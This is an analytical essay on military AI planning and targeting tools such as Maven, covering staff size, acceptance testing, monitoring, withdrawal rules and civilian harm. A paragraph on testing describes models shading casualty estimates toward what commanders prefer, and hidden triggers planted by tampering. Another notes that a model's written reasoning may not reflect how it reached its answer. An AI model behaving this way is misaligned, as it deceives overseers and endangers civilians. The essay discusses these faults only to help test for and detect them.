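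There is a good case for trying this, because large staffs spend much of their time collecting and reformatting information. But as Richards and Arrington acknowledge, a headquarters also needs spare people to keep working when it loses its network or a section chief. If each fuel planner has a one in ten chance of being ill, asleep or dead when a crisis comes, a headquarters with one planner will have none available in one crisis out of ten, while a headquarters with three will have none in about one out of 1,000.

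The staff college experiment suggests how much a staff could slow down if the network failed. Mission analysis by hand took about 70 person-hours there, so a staff of two would need about 35 hours each, assuming they still knew how to do it.

In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has served on staffs at the White House and the Pentagon, thinks agencies can automate much routine staff work but warns that too much automation will weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Canter also expects trouble if teams that depend on one another automate at different speeds. Junior officers learn to judge an estimate largely by writing bad ones and having a senior officer criticize them. If software writes the estimates, the army may find in ten years that its majors cannot review them, and it can't hire replacements from outside. This is a prediction, since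 nobody has followed automated military staffs for that long.

Richards and Arrington propose a pilot in which one headquarters tests different staff designs. The pilot would be most informative if the organisers also cut the network without warning, removed a section chief halfway through, and ran the same exercise with a staff of the usual size. A headquarters that adopts a smaller staff could plan without the software one day a month, to maintain the staff's ability to plan unaided and to check how much of it is left.

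### Testing the tool with its users

The vendor's accuracy figure describes the software alone, so an acceptance test has to include the people who will use it. Testers can give the same problems to similar staffs, some with the tool and some without it, and score the tool's answers separately. They should count the wrong recommendations each staff accepts, the right ones it rejects and what it misses altogether. They need to set the pass mark in advance, and the vendor should not do the scoring.

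The workload in a test matters as much as the problems. Reviewers who handle ten recommendations in a quiet room may catch 80 per cent of the errors, but only 40 per cent on a night with 1,000 recommendations. The proportion of errors should also be realistic, so that reviewers are no more suspicious than in service, but this requires a large test. If no error gets past the reviewers in 750 recommendations, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that errors will get through in fewer than four of every 1,000 recommendations.

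Rosen and Anderson-Samways list faults that ordinary tests can miss. A model may produce the answers officers prefer, for instance by lowering its estimate of civilian casualties when a high one would hinder the mission. Testers can check for this by asking the same question twice and including the commander's preferred answer in only one version. An enemy may feed the system false sensor data, so some testers should try this too. The hardest fault to find is a hidden trigger, planted by tampering, that changes the model's behavior only when a particular condition appears. No acceptance test of reasonable length can rule that out, so the headquarters has to keep monitoring the tool after it enters service.

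### Monitoring and withdrawal

A tool's software, data and users change after it enters service, so a headquarters should repeat part of the acceptance test after each new version of the model and whenever the tool is used in a new region or against a new enemy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep logs and readable records of their reasoning. Logs of what each reviewer opened, and for how long, are more dependable than the records of reasoning, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

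Rejection rates are useful but ambiguous. In the invented headquarters, reviewers reject 65 recommendations a day at first. If they reject only 20 after three months, either the tool has improved or they have stopped checking. The planted errors can show which, because reviewers who are still checking will catch as many of them as before.

Before commanders come to depend on a tool, they should decide what would make them withdraw it. They might suspend it if the catch rate stays below 70 per cent for two weeks, or if a sample shows that one of its databases is badly out of date. After a single grave error, they could pause its use for one class of target while other work continues. In the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

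A tool becomes harder to withdraw as more people use it. The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026, which is meant to secure its funding, and by September more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A command that has already cut the staff who could do the work by hand can't suspend the software in the middle of a war, even if its rules allow it.

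### The rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, monitoring for changes that call for new tests, and clear procedures for switching functions off. The directive does not cover decision support, so software that picks a target for a pilot needs neither senior review, even though a missile that finds the same target itself may need both.

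The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify who must approve a planning tool or how many errors are acceptable.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. SIPRI (2025), the Swedish peace research institute, likewise finds that both autonomous weapons and decision support affect people's role in targeting. Extending every requirement to all headquarters software would overload the three officials with reviews of routine tools such as spreadsheets. Extending the requirements only to tools that nominate targets or recommend lethal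 force would cover most of the danger.

The same order could also loosen the rules. It directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators. Suppliers have also lost some influence. Since January, Pentagon policy has required them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Limits on a planning tool will therefore have to come mainly from the law and the armed forces.

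Britain's rules are wider. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) covers AI across the department, including software that only gives advice. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles, including accountability, traceability and reliability. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that the alliance acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and the principles apply to it. Japan's first basic policy on military AI, from July 2024, requires human involvement because AI makes errors and can be biased. Under such principles, each headquarters still decides how long a review should take or how old an image can be.

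### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

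Public information is the most valuable of these additions, because it does not come from the database that was wrong. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. Unless the people who maintain them fix an entry that Maven has flagged, the same building can reappear on the next list, perhaps in a system without the new checks. The command should track how many flagged entries are corrected and how long the corrections take.

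The new alerts could also make analysts check less. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag bad intelligence before it could do so, and more will expect it now. The Pentagon could test this with 100 former military buildings that are now schools or clinics and 100 that are still in military use. Analysts would review them with and without the new alerts, and the software would give no alert for some of the schools. If analysts miss more of those schools with the alerts than without them, the alerts are causing new errors even if they prevent others.

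### Faster targeting and restraint

Better checks reduce wrong strikes, but a force that finds targets faster may cause more destruction even if every strike is lawful. Shereshevsky makes this argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The law of war allows armed forces to attack military targets but does not oblige them to. In practice they have often held back, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and strike everything. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If lawful strikes killed an average of one civilian in every five attacks, striking all the targets from the human process would kill 20 civilians a year, and striking all those from the AI system would kill 3,650.

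The counterargument is that better information can spare civilians. The article in *JUSTICE* argues that, until data show otherwise, AI may help commanders uphold the law because it lets them cover more sources in real time. A commander who knows when a building is empty can strike it then. Both arguments can be right. If a tool halves civilian deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

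Somalia offers an early but imperfect test of whether such tools reduce civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early image-recognition software did so there after its introduction in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before the software was introduced and 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

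Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the old rate, the extra strikes alone would have raised the toll to about 60, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. That fits the restraint argument, but it doesn't show that Maven was the cause. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the rules for strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

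Shabibi describes a case that shows how better detection can lead to harm. During the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and it has not released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software found the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in deciding what it was.

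Shereshevsky and Shany suggest changing the rule that forbids civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. For strikes that use decision support, the law could presume that civilian harm above a fixed level is illegal, or allow such harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that states would struggle to define a high-value target, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A commander can limit the number of targets to what reviewers can properly check without waiting for a new treaty. In the invented headquarters, where each review took half an hour, that limit was 480 a day. Such a limit does more to prevent errors than to restore restraint, since 480 lawful strikes a day would still be an enormous number. It is also unclear how much of the destruction the software causes. Shereshevsky leaves open whether bitter enemies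 fighting in a city would destroy much less without it, or would strike as widely as their staffs could manage.
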